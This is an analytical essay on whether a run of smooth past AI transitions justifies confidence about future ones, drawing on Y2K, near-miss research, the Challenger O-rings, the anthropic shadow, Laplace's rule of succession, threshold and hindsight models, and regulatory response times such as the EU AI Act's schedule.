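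Inertia protects people much better against some harms than others. When an employer is slow to automate, its workers may keep their jobs longer. But a hospital that has never adopted AI can still be attacked by a criminal who uses it, and the hospital can be more vulnerable if it is also slow to update its defences. This inertia may not last, either. Many of the costs that slowed firms down came from reorganising work around a new tool, and AI agents that can operate existing software as an employee does would avoid some of them. Altman misjudged how quickly exposure would grow after 2023, so there is little reason to trust anyone who is confident that its growth will stay slow.

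### Protective work and the year 2000

When people prevent a disaster, the lack of damage can make their work look unnecessary. This is the preparedness paradox. It arises because nobody can observe one of the numbers in a simple subtraction:

harm prevented = harm without the work − harm that occurred

If little harm occurred, there may have been little danger, or a great danger and effective work.

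The standard example is the year 2000 problem, or Y2K. Programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many programs would treat 2000 as 1900. Peter de Jager, a computer engineer, noticed this in 1977 on his first day as an operator at IBM. His managers told him to relax because nothing would happen for another 23 years. In 1993 he published a warning called "Doomsday 2000". In the second half of the decade, governments and companies began checking and rewriting software on a huge scale.

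The consulting firm Gartner estimated that the work would cost $300 billion to $600 billion worldwide. The US Department of Commerce put the American share at about $100 billion. Both figures are rough, partly because many organisations also replaced computers they would soon have replaced anyway.

Midnight passed with only a few serious failures. About 10,000 British card machines stopped working a few days before the new year because they were already processing dates in 2000. American spy satellites sent unreadable data for about three days because of a faulty patch meant to prevent Y2K problems. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and produced wrong estimates of the risk of Down's syndrome for 154 of them. Staff didn't find the fault until May. Four women who had been told their risk was low gave birth to babies with the condition.

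Sceptics think most of the money was wasted. Their best evidence is that Italy, Russia and South Korea prepared far less than the United States or Britain and had similarly few failures. Many small businesses and American schools also prepared little and got through without much trouble. The Australian economist John Quiggin, among others, concluded that fixing most systems after they failed would have been much cheaper.

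The comparison between countries is weaker than it looks. Russia depended less on computers, which may explain why it avoided a crisis. Countries that started late could use methods and tools that others had already paid for. Software companies also sent corrected versions of their products to customers everywhere, including those who had spent nothing on the problem. A country could therefore benefit from protective work that doesn't appear in its own budget.

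The small businesses' experience is harder to dismiss, because they operated in the same countries as the big spenders. Many used standard software that suppliers had already corrected, but their experience still suggests that waiting for a failure was reasonable where a failure would do little damage. It would have been unwise for a bank's central records or an air traffic control system. Even if the first $100 billion of spending prevented a great deal of damage, the sceptics may be right that the last $100 billion achieved little.

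Tests run before 2000 give the best evidence that the Y2K danger was real. Engineers set the clocks on unrepaired computer systems forward to 2000 and watched some of them fail. Such a test shows what would have happened to the system tested if no one had repaired it, without harming anyone.

Protective work probably explains part of the calm around AI too. OpenAI said that ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for images of American candidates in the month before the 2024 election. We can't tell from that number how much harm the refusals prevented, since most requests may have been harmless and people could use other image generators. Similar doubts apply to the staged release of GPT-2 and to recent limits on access to models that are good at hacking. Researchers can reduce these doubts by testing the same model with and without its safeguards, much as the Y2K engineers tested unrepaired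 software.

Protective work can fairly be counted as a kind of adaptability, because people noticed a danger and dealt with it early, and the Y2K programme is an impressive example of cooperation between competitors and governments. The conclusion should then be that society will cope if people do this work again. Using the quiet outcome to argue that the warnings were exaggerated makes people less likely to do it. Y2K was also an unusually easy danger to prepare for, since engineers knew what the fault was, how to fix it and when it would strike.

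### Why near misses reassure people

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, at least partly by chance. It ought to be a warning, but experiments suggest that people often treat it as a success.

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate the manager of a space project. Some read that the mission had succeeded, others that it had failed, and others that it had narrowly avoided failure. Participants showed a form of outcome bias, giving the manager similar ratings for the near miss and the success but significantly different ones for the failure.

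In further experiments, Dillon and Tinsley found that people who knew about an earlier near miss chose a riskier option than people who didn't. This could be sensible, because surviving a danger is some evidence that it is smaller than we thought. But participants felt safer and took more risk even when their stated odds of failure were the same. An official who still gives the same odds of a disaster may therefore have become more willing to risk one.

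*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) examined decisions about hurricanes and about an oil rig in the path of a storm. People who saw an earlier near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and took more risks, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more likely to take precautions.

If a hurricane weakens just before it reaches a city, residents can conclude that their city is safe or that it escaped only because the storm weakened. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, calls the first a "resilient" near miss and the second a "vulnerable" one. Information about the harm that nearly happened pushes residents towards the second conclusion. She thinks it does this by changing how bad they imagine the consequences would be, not how likely they think the event is. Two people who hear the same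 facts about a coming storm may therefore respond differently if they interpreted the last one differently.

AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses* points out that the labels describe ways of seeing an event. People find near misses reassuring much more often than alarming. But the evidence comes mostly from imagined scenarios, and people may behave differently when their own house is at risk. Dillon mentions a study of South Carolina residents in 1996, when Hurricane Bertha missed the state and Hurricane Fran approached two months later. Unnecessary evacuations for Bertha played only a minor role in people's decisions about Fran.

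To find out whether a quiet outcome was luck, we can ask what stopped the harm. If a safeguard stopped it, we can test whether it would still work under slightly different conditions. If a chance event stopped it, we learn little from the quiet outcome about how well anyone coped. According to Tinsley, most disasters that people cause follow near misses. To know how often near misses lead to disaster, we would also need to count the ones that didn't, which people are less likely to investigate.

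Organisations don't always record near misses. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014) describes research by Peter Madsen on two decades of uncrewed NASA missions, which found that people were less likely to report near misses when NASA put less emphasis on safety. A short list of near misses can therefore mean that a system is safe or that nobody is reporting its problems. This matters for AI because developers are usually the first to find out when a model does something dangerous in a test, and they can often decide whether to tell anyone.

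### The Challenger O-rings

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the rocket boosters. Two rubber O-rings were supposed to seal the joint, but they had stiffened in the cold.

Engineers had known about damage to the O-rings since the second shuttle flight, in November 1981. The sociologist Diane Vaughan explained in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) how they came to accept it. When they found a damaged ring, they investigated, identified a cause, calculated that the ring could lose more material and still work, and recorded the damage as an acceptable risk. Similar damage then no longer alarmed them, because they had seen it before. When they found worse damage, they repeated the process, and the range they considered normal grew. Vaughan called this the normalisation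 of deviance.

Vaughan argued that the engineers and managers mostly followed the rules and believed the joint was safe. She found this more worrying than what many people believed, that managers had knowingly broken the rules to keep to the schedule. Each decision looked reasonable given the one before it, but the last one would have shocked an outsider who had seen only the original design, which allowed for no damage at all.

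The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the Rogers Commission that investigated the accident, was harsher about NASA's reasoning. In an appendix to its report, he discussed a flight on which gas had eroded an O-ring a third of the way through. NASA had taken this to mean there was a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that a safety factor describes how much extra load something can bear without damage. If a beam in a bridge cracks a third of the way through under the load the bridge was designed to carry, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it's still standing. The O-rings weren't meant to erode, so the erosion was a sign that engineers did not understand the joint.

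He also compared estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle. NASA's managers put it at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers gave figures closer to 1 in 100. The shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster, which sounds like support for the managers. But if the engineers were right, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was still:

0.99²⁴ ≈ 0.79

If the managers were right, the probability of the shuttle's record was almost 1. The record was therefore only about 1.3 times as likely under their estimate as under the alternative, so it hardly supports their estimate. Over its whole history, the shuttle programme lost two vehicles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

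The damaged rings were much more informative than the count of safe flights. Of the 24 flights before *Challenger*, seven had known O-ring damage. On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting for warmer weather, but their managers overruled them after NASA objected. The discussion concentrated on flights with damage, where the effect of temperature was unclear because damage had occurred at both 53°F (12°C) and 75°F (24°C).

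As Max Bazerman points out in *The Power of Noticing*, nobody asked for the temperatures of the 17 flights without known damage. Including them makes the pattern plain. All four flights at 63°F or below had damage, compared with only three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones was about 1 in 300. (There are 346,104 ways to choose seven flights from 24, and only 1,140 of them include those four.)

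Bazerman writes that the full data gave *Challenger* a greater than 99% chance of failure. That figure is believable for some damage to the rings, but not for the loss of the shuttle. In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley estimated the chance of a catastrophic joint failure at 13% or more at the forecast temperature of 31°F, compared with about 2% at 60°F. If the true figure was near 13%, *Challenger* was probably going to survive the launch. Had it survived, NASA would have had a 25th success and a reason to think that cold weather was safe.

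NASA made a similar mistake with *Columbia*, which broke up on its return to Earth in 2003 after a piece of insulating foam damaged its wing. According to BYU News, foam had come loose in the same way on at least seven earlier launches.

Something similar could happen with AI if developers keep releasing models with a known fault because the last release caused no disaster. Pachocki has said that OpenAI is less able to monitor its models by reading their reasoning. If the company released several more models this way and nothing went wrong, it might come to regard weaker monitoring as normal. The safe releases would be some evidence about those models, but they wouldn't improve the monitoring.

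### Catastrophes that would leave no record

No investigation of the past could detect one kind of luck, that of having escaped extinction. If a catastrophe had killed everyone, nobody would be here to record it, so everyone who looks back finds a history without one. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that this makes history look safer than it was. They called the hidden part of the record the anthropic shadow and were concerned mainly with natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes.

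In their simplest model, a catastrophe has a probability P of happening in some period, and humanity has a probability Q of surviving it. The probability that the catastrophe happened, given that people are still around to ask, is:

PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ)

If P is 50% and Q is 10%, this comes to 0.05 ÷ 0.55, or about 9%. Survivors would find the catastrophe in only 9% of possible histories, although it had a 50% chance of happening. Ćirković and his co-authors said that survivors would therefore underestimate the danger by a factor of 5.5. The factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero, and they concluded that we can learn nothing from the historical record about events that would certainly kill everyone.

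The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replied that survival is itself evidence that the danger is small. Suppose we don't know whether P is 50% or 1% per century, and Q is still 10%. The chance of surviving a century is 55% if P is 50%, and 99.1% if P is 1%. After ten centuries of survival, the evidence favours the lower figure by a factor of:

(0.991 ÷ 0.55)¹⁰ ≈ 360

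Ćirković and his co-authors were right that survivors see too few catastrophes for any given level of danger. But Thomas argues that survivors should also think a high level of danger less likely in the first place, and that the two effects cancel out. He imagines an observer on Mars who would have been safe whatever happened on Earth. She and a person on Earth would see the same record, and he argues they should draw the same conclusion from it.

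This objection seems right, at least on ordinary assumptions. In an online discussion of the paper that Eli Rose (2024) started, Lukas Finnveden thought something like an anthropic shadow could return if people reasoned as though they were random members of an unusually narrow group, such as those alive at one stage of a civilisation's history. He didn't find that way of reasoning attractive.

The dispute matters little for most of the crises people fear from AI, because plenty of people would survive to observe them. If chat assistants had caused a banking collapse or ruined an election, we would know. With a 99.9% chance of survival and P still at 50%, the factor of 5.5 falls to about 1.0005. Even for extinction, the few years since ChatGPT's release are too short to be reassuring, whichever side is right.

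A more ordinary selection bias is a bigger problem for the record of chat assistants, because surveys of employed people miss those no firm hired. But these people are still alive, so researchers can correct the record by finding and questioning them.

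## Calculating how much a run of smooth transitions proves

Suppose someone has checked the record, added the people whom surveys missed, and still counts five AI advances that society absorbed smoothly. We can use probability theory to estimate how strongly those five cases support expecting the sixth to go smoothly too. The answers range from very reassuring to almost useless, depending on assumptions that people seldom state. The inputs below, including the number five, are illustrative because nobody has measured how often societies fail to absorb a technology.

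### Counting successes

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out the simplest method in the 18th century. After n successes and no failures, his rule of succession gives the probability that the next case will also succeed as:

(n + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

Five smooth transitions give 6/7, or about 86%. To derive the rule, we assume that every transition has the same unknown chance p of going smoothly, and that at the start every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. A run of n successes has probability pⁿ, so it makes high values of p more credible. The rule is the average of p after this adjustment:

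∫pⁿ⁺¹ dp ÷ ∫pⁿ dp = (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

This is the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, which matters a lot with only five real cases.

The rule gives a lower chance that the next m cases will all go smoothly: (n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1), which for five more transitions is 6/11, or 55%. Under the rule, the chance that no transition will ever fail is zero, however long the record. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2024) discusses this odd consequence. In 1932 the biologist Haldane avoided it by giving some initial probability to the hypothesis that failure never happens. If that hypothesis starts at 50%, five successes raise it to 6/7, and the chance that the next case will succeed becomes 48/49, or 98%. People who think humans can adapt to almost anything are in effect starting from a similar belief, so the same five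 cases reassure them more.

Another method needs no starting belief. If transitions fail at a rate f, five in a row will go smoothly with probability (1 − f)⁵. The highest failure rate that would still produce such a run at least 5% of the time is:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 45%

This is an upper bound, so the true failure rate could be far lower. But five successes are too few to rule out a rate of almost half. It would take 59 smooth transitions in a row to bring the bound below 5%.

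### Why the order of the cases matters

Both methods treat transitions like tosses of one biased coin. Laplace's rule assumes that the trials are independent and that all values of p are equally likely beforehand (Zabell 1989). The upper bound also assumes independence, but it doesn't require all values of p to be equally likely.

A more general assumption is exchangeability, which means that the order of the cases carries no information. As Zabell explains, Bruno de Finetti proved that an endless exchangeable series of successes and failures must have a long-run success rate p. The probability of any particular sequence with k successes in N cases is then the average of pᵏ(1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ over the possible values of p. Anyone who accepts exchangeability for AI transitions is therefore treating them like tosses of a coin with unknown bias.

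We can test whether we accept exchangeability by imagining that five of six transitions went smoothly and one went badly, but we don't know which. Under exchangeability, the chance that the last one went badly is 1 in 6. If we knew that the last advance was ten times as large as the others, most of us would put the chance much higher.

It is also doubtful that the five transitions were independent. The same few companies made most of the systems, the same governments responded, and low exposure may have kept all five transitions calm. If one circumstance explains all five, they provide little more evidence than a single case, for which Laplace's rule gives 2/3. The result also depends on what counts as a transition. Someone who counts 50 model releases as 50 transitions gets 51/52, or 98%, from the same events. Laplace warned about a related problem in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*,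 where he wrote that counting cases supposes they are equally possible and called determining unequal possibilities "one of the most delicate points of the theory of chance".

### When the next jump is larger

Suppose society copes with any capability jump up to some size T and fails above it. We don't know T, but before seeing any evidence, we think it is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 10. Society then absorbs several jumps of size 1, and the next jump has size 5.

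At the start, the chance of coping with a jump of size 5 was 50%. The smooth record rules out thresholds below 1, which leaves the range from 1 to 10:

P(T > 5 | T > 1) = 5/9 ≈ 56%

All of this increase comes from the first jump. Once we know that T is above 1, we know that society will cope with the next jump of size 1, so seeing it do so teaches us nothing. After 100 such jumps, Laplace's rule would give 99% for the next case, but the chance of coping with size 5 would still be 56%. A single success at size 4 would raise that chance to 5/6, or 83%.

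The model also shows that the argument from past absorption works well if the next jump has size 1 again, because society is then certain to cope. Treating the next jump as the same size could be right if strain depends on proportional change.

The same record proves more with a different prior. Suppose T lies between 0.1 and 100, and is as likely to fall between 0.1 and 1 as between 1 and 10 or between 10 and 100. Statisticians call this a log-uniform prior. The chance of coping with size 5 starts at about 43% and rises to about 65%:

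before: log(100 ÷ 5) ÷ log(100 ÷ 0.1) ≈ 43%

after: log(100 ÷ 5) ÷ log(100 ÷ 1) ≈ 65%

Smooth transitions raise the probability by a larger factor under the log-uniform prior because it gave the small jumps a higher chance of causing trouble. Under either prior, Bayes' rule divides the starting probability by P(T > 1), the chance of coping with a jump of size 1. That chance was 90% under the uniform prior, so a success raises the probability by a factor of only 1 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 1.1. It was 67% under the log-uniform prior, which gives a factor of 1.5.

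So it matters whether people were alarmed beforehand. Someone who in 2022 gave ChatGPT a one-in-three chance of causing a crisis now has good reason to be more optimistic, even about larger jumps. But if they had expected ChatGPT to be harmless and feared much more capable systems, they would have learned little about those systems from being right about ChatGPT.

The range we assume at the start matters even more than the shape of the prior.

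| Prior for the threshold T | Chance of coping with size 5, before | After absorbing size 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0 to 6 | 17% | 20% |
| Uniform, 0 to 10 | 50% | 56% |
| Log-uniform, 0.1 to 100 | 43% | 65% |
| Uniform, 0 to 100 | 95% | 96% |

With a sharp threshold, then, most of the final answer comes from what we believed before the first jump.

A defender of the argument can fairly object that real societies don't have sharp thresholds. Perhaps risk adds up, so that a jump of size 5 is as dangerous as five jumps of size 1. If q is the chance of surviving a jump of size 1, the chance of surviving a jump of size 5 is then q⁵. With Laplace's starting assumption about q, the chance of surviving the larger jump is 17% at first, 55% after five smooth jumps of size 1, and 95% after 100. In this model, a long run of small successes is good evidence that society would survive a larger jump.

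The threshold T could also change. If people learn from each jump they absorb, T might rise by 10% each time. With the uniform prior from 0 to 10, the chance of coping with a jump of size 5 after five smooth jumps of size 1 would then be 77% instead of 56%. Iterative deployment is supposed to bring this benefit. But people may also come to depend on AI and lose the skills or alternatives they would need in an emergency. If T falls by 10% each time instead, the chance is only 18%. Five smooth jumps of size 1 are compatible with either trend, so we would need separate evidence of whether people are learning or becoming dependent.

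### What misremembered cases do to the odds

So far the record has been accurate. To see what hindsight does to it, suppose that society is either robust, in which case 90% of transitions go smoothly, or fragile, in which case 50% do. We start with even odds. Each accurately recorded smooth transition is 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8 times as likely in a robust society, so five of them favour robustness by:

1.8⁵ ≈ 19 to 1

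That raises our confidence that society is robust from 50% to 95%.

Now suppose that people later remember half of all rough transitions as smooth, and remember every smooth one correctly. In a robust society, the chance that a transition is remembered as smooth is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. In a fragile one it is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Five transitions remembered as smooth then favour robustness by only:

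(0.95 ÷ 0.75)⁵ ≈ 3.3 to 1

Our confidence should be about 77%. A person who doesn't allow for the faulty memories will still be 95% confident. We would need 13 cases remembered this way to have as much evidence as five remembered accurately.

| Share of rough cases remembered as smooth | Odds in favour of robust after five cases | Confidence in robust |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19 to 1 | 95% |
| 25% | 7.1 to 1 | 88% |
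| 50% | 3.3 to 1 | 77% |
| 75% | 1.7 to 1 | 63% |
| 100% | 1 to 1 | 50% |

Nobody knows which row applies to AI. The experiments on hindsight found moderate distortions, but none measured what share of rough transitions people remember as smooth. For severe crises that share must be close to zero, because people would not forget that the banks had closed. The lower rows are more plausible for harm that fell on a few people, such as the volunteer moderators or translators.

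The forecast for the next case changes less than our confidence in robustness does. If the records are accurate, the chance that another similar transition will go smoothly is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 88%. If half the rough cases are misremembered as smooth, it is 81%. The risk of a rough transition therefore rises from 12% to 19%, which is worth preparing for but hardly makes it reckless to rely on a smooth one.

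Checking the record can change the odds more than a general allowance for bad memory does. If we find that one of the five transitions was rough and confirm that the other four were smooth, the odds become 1.8⁴ × (0.1 ÷ 0.5) ≈ 2.1 to 1, or 68% confidence. If two were rough, confidence falls to about 19%.

These results depend on what counts as rough. If emergency bans count, as they do at level 3 of the scale used for chat assistants, the abuse of Grok may make one transition rough. If only the failure of an essential function counts, none was. But even a fragile society would get through most transitions without such a failure. Suppose a robust society has a 99% chance of avoiding one in each transition, and a fragile society has a 90% chance. Five transitions without such a failure then favour robustness by only (0.99 ÷ 0.90)⁵ ≈ 1.6 to 1. Defining a crisis more strictly therefore makes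 it easier to show that there was none, but makes that finding weaker evidence that society is robust.

Hindsight is probably a smaller weakness in the argument than the possibility that the next jump will be larger than past ones. On these inputs, hindsight lowers the forecast for a similar case by seven percentage points. In the threshold model, where everyone remembers the past perfectly, the chance of coping is 100% for another jump of size 1 but 56% for a jump of size 5.

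### Russell's chicken and the reference class

In *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), Bertrand Russell described a chicken that a man feeds every day of its life until he wrings its neck. If the man has fed it 100 times by the last morning, Laplace's rule gives a 99% chance that he will feed it again.

Russell didn't dismiss every inference from a good record, although people often cite his chicken to do so. In the same chapter, *On Induction*, he argued that we must either accept some principle of induction or give up expecting bread to nourish us. He also pointed out that probability is relative to what we know. Someone who has seen many swans, all of them white, may reasonably expect the next one to be white, even though black swans exist. But they should be less confident if they also know that colour varies a lot within many species.

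The chicken's mistake was understandable because it knew nothing about why people keep chickens. We have more information about AI. For example, OpenAI's chief scientist expects further jumps at least as large as past ones. He could be wrong, but relying only on the calm since 2022 leaves out relevant information.

Russell also considered a common defence of such reasoning, that people have always worried that the future would be different and it has always turned out much like the past. He replied that this gives us experience only of "past futures", and that we need to know whether "future futures" will resemble them. Although past false alarms show that warnings are often wrong, they can't by themselves show that the next advance will be like the last.

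The chicken's chances also depend on how we classify its last morning. The man brought food on nearly all the mornings he came to the yard, but nearly all chickens raised for meat end up slaughtered. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and it also affects forecasts about AI. A new model is a software release, and thousands of those have passed without incident. If it changes as much work as industrialisation did, it belongs with industrialisation, when average wages lagged for decades. If it is the first system that can do most AI research without people, there are no earlier cases.

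Philosophers usually treat this as a problem for frequentism, which defines probability by how often something happens. Alan Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the other main interpretations of probability have versions of it, including the one that treats probabilities as degrees of belief. So even if we call our forecast a personal judgement, we still have to decide which past cases should inform it.

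Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, argue that statistical tools can't solve the reference class problem for a single individual, but that making predictions about many individuals at once reduces it. An insurer with a million customers, for example, can check its forecasts against what happens and correct them. The next large AI advance is a single case, so learning afterwards that we had chosen the wrong class would help us little.

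### Norton on what licenses an induction

In *A Material Theory of Induction* (2003), the philosopher of science John Norton compares two arguments to explain why some inferences from a few cases succeed and others fail. The first is that some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C, so all samples do. The second is that some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples do. The arguments have the same form, but only the first is reliable, because samples of an element generally have the same physical properties, while "wax" is a name for various mixtures.

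Norton concludes that facts about its subject make an induction good, and that no universal rule does. Laplace's sunrise calculation also needed support from such facts because, as Norton notes elsewhere, Laplace had to assume that the sunrises were independent of one another.

The category "AI advance" may be uniform, like "bismuth", or varied, like "wax". A chat assistant and a slightly better one may be similar enough in their social effects for the first to be evidence about the second, because people use both in much the same ways and can correct the answers of both. An agent that acts on its own for days is also called "AI", but its mistakes may take effect before anyone reads them. Five smooth releases of chat assistants are evidence about how society would absorb this agent only if some fact connects the two.

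Norton's discussion of curve fitting also applies to the choice of prior. Scientists often prefer the simplest curve that fits their data, but which curve looks simplest depends on the variables they plot. He argues that they choose well only when their variables match the underlying physical reality. In the threshold model, a prior that is flat on an ordinary scale is not flat on a logarithmic one, and the rules of probability don't determine which scale to use. To choose one, we would have to find out how the strain on society grows with AI capability.

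His account is useful in practice because it places the risk of error in specific claims that we can investigate. It's much easier to investigate whether companies can still switch off a particular system, or whether hospitals could work without it, than to judge whether "the future will be like the past" is reliable in general.

*The Facts of the Matter*, a critique of Norton's theory, argues that the main disputes about induction are more about values, such as what standards of evidence to demand, than about facts. This seems at least partly right about AI. Two people could agree that the next transition has an 81% chance of going smoothly and still disagree about whether to go ahead. For a new photo editor, 81% would be plenty, but most people would want far better odds if a failure could cut off the electricity.

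### What markets, law and repair would have to guarantee

The best reply in defense of past absorption as evidence relies on why society coped, rather than how many times it did. On this view, society coped because firms abandon products that fail, courts and regulators punish harm, and engineers repair faults. These safeguards will all still be there when the next system arrives.

Laplace reasoned similarly about the sunrise. From 5,000 years of sunrises, he calculated odds of about 1.8 million to one that the sun would rise the next day. He added that the odds were far better for someone who understood what governs the days and seasons. Knowing how something works can justify more confidence than a long run of past cases alone.

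In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) accept that the history of institutions is a substantial reason to be cautious about predictions of catastrophe. They point out that aviation, nuclear energy, medicine and finance all developed standards, regulators and professional practices for managing hazards. But they conclude that this history shows only that improvement is possible, not that safeguards will be adequate for a particular AI system.

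If we understand a mechanism, we also know when it would stop protecting us. Russell noted that the sun would fail to rise if a large body struck the earth and stopped its rotation, without breaking any law of motion. Markets, courts and engineers could likewise work as they always have and still fail to contain a harm that doesn't meet the conditions they need.

Markets correct a harm best when the buyer suffers it. A firm that loses money on unreliable AI will stop paying for it. But if a criminal uses a developer's AI model to attack a hospital, the hospital can't punish the developer by switching to a competitor, because it isn't the customer. Markets seldom make developers pay for such harm without help from the law.

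For the law to deter a developer, victims must be able to show who harmed them, and the developer must be able to pay. If a system has a probability p of causing harm L, and the company's assets are worth A, the most it can expect to pay is:

p × min(L, A)

When the harm is ten times the company's assets, the company faces at most a tenth of the expected cost. Lawsuits therefore discourage moderate harms much better than enormous ones. Regulators can act before any harm occurs, but they then have to recognise the danger without a disaster as evidence.

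Repair has the most requirements. Sienicki and Sienicki describe one possible sequence: detecting a problem, understanding it, deciding what to do and intervening, although automatic limits can sometimes act before anyone understands the cause. Somebody must have the authority and the practical means to stop the system. Stopping it must not do more damage than leaving it on, which becomes harder to ensure once essential services depend on it. Enough people and equipment must also survive to make the repair. Whether all this can happen fast enough is a further question. Aviation became safer partly because investigators studied each crash and manufacturers changed their aircraft. That works because a crash leaves the investigators, the factories and nearly all passengers on other flights unharmed.

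The mechanisms also have to fail independently. If three safeguards each stop 90% of dangerous faults and their failures are independent, 0.1³ = 0.1% of faults get past all three. If the same weakness defeats all three, up to 10% do, which is 100 times as many. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that shared infrastructure, information or technical assumptions can make several safeguards fail together. For example, if developers, regulators and security firms all used the same AI model to look for faults, they would all miss any fault the model couldn't detect.

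Most of these conditions probably hold for the next slightly better chat assistant. Users notice many of its mistakes, its maker can withdraw it, and the people who would repair the damage don't yet depend on it heavily. The conditions are much less certain to hold for a system whose reasoning its developers can no longer read.

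## Comparing the speed of change with the speed of response

Markets, courts and engineers all take time to contain a harm, so an advance no larger than earlier ones can still overwhelm them if it arrives too quickly. Suppose AI halves the number of people working in some occupation. If this takes 30 years, the occupation shrinks by about 2.3% a year. When careers last 40 years, about 2.5% of workers retire each year anyway, so employers can make the whole reduction by hiring fewer beginners. If it takes two years, the occupation shrinks by 29% a year, and most of the people who leave are in the middle of their careers.

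Public institutions have a similar limit. A regulator that can deal with two new problems a year would easily keep up if 20 appeared over 40 years. If the same 20 appeared over two years, it would have dealt with only four by the end, and some of the 16 still waiting might be getting worse.

Slow change gives people time to respond, though they may not use it, as the Swing riots showed. But when change is fast, even people who are paying attention may run out of time.

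### The adaptation cycle

A society can limit the harm from AI by controlling which systems exist and who can use them. It can also take those things as given and reduce the damage that follows, which Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, call adaptation. (Climate policy has a similar division between cutting emissions and building flood defences.) They describe adaptation as a cycle with three steps:

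1. Identify and assess the risks that AI creates or makes worse.
2. Find possible responses and choose among them.
3. Put the chosen responses into practice and measure how well they work.

The cycle then starts again with whatever risk is left, and an adaptable society can keep going through it.

Criminals can use AI to write convincing emails that trick employees into giving away access to a company's files. Once the company understands the threat, it can make its employees' contact details harder to find, so that criminals send fewer emails. It can train staff and let only a few of them open sensitive files, so that fewer emails succeed. It can also plant false documents among the real ones, so that a successful thief learns less. The company then has to check whether any of these measures worked.

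Any of the three steps can hold up the others. People understood the dangers of smoking for decades before governments did much about them, so the delay was in the third step. With AI, the first step may also be slow, because AI's part in a harm is often much harder to trace than tobacco's, as Bernardi and colleagues point out. They warn that AI may create problems faster than society can put solutions into practice, and that this is most serious where a short delay does permanent damage. If a government responds to a wave of job losses only after they have caused political unrest, it has to deal with the unrest as well as help people find work.

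People can begin responding before harm occurs. Developers can test a system before releasing it, and governments can prepare for abilities they expect AI to acquire. For example, two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, funded work on protecting infrastructure because they expected AI tools that find software faults to become widely available.

### How far capability grows during a response

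If a response takes L months, and some measure of AI capability doubles every d months, then capability grows during the response by a factor of:

2^(L/d)

| Doubling time | Growth in 6 months | Growth in 12 months | Growth in 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 7 months | 1.8 times | 3.3 times | 11 times |
| 4 months | 2.8 times | 8 times | 64 times |

Suppose legislators take two years to pass a law about the AI systems they see around them. If capability doubles every year, systems will be four times as capable by the time the law passes. If it doubles every four months, they will be 64 times as capable. To limit the increase to a factor of four in the second case, legislators would have to pass the law within two doublings, or eight months.

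The best-known doubling times come from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It measures task length by how long a task takes a skilled person, and estimates the length of task that a system can complete half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) reports that this length doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave a doubling time of 4.2 months, using METR's figures for tasks that systems complete 80% of the time.

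If a response takes two years, a doubling time of 196 days gives growth of about 13 times over that period, 4.2 months gives about 52 times, and 89 days gives almost 300 times. These estimates come largely from the same measurements and differ mainly in the starting date, so none of them alone is a reliable basis for a forecast two years ahead. METR also considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, and the best systems reached that length in spring 2026.

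Task length also doesn't measure the burden on society, so a 64-fold increase in it doesn't mean 64 times as many harms or as much work for regulators. When systems progressed from one-minute to two-minute tasks, hardly anyone outside the industry needed to respond. Progress from one day to two might matter much more, or it might matter little for years because few organisations use systems that way. METR's tasks are also mostly technical, such as programming, and a system that fails half the time needs someone to check its work.

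Some remedies also stay useful much longer than others. A rule about how chatbots must label their answers may be obsolete once people mostly use agents. A hospital that has backup power and can treat patients without its computers is better protected against an attack by any AI system, including one that doesn't exist yet. The calculation is most worrying for remedies that depend on what current systems can do.

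### The dates of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act gives a real response time for a large piece of legislation.

| Date | What happened or is due to happen | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the law | 0 |
| November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT | 19 |
| December 2023 | Parliament and member states agree on the main terms | 32 |
| August 2024 | The law enters into force | 39 |
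| February 2025 | The first bans apply | 45 |
| August 2025 | Duties begin for makers of general-purpose models | 51 |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | 63 |
| December 2027 | Duties begin for high-risk uses such as hiring | 79 |
| August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk AI inside regulated products | 87 |

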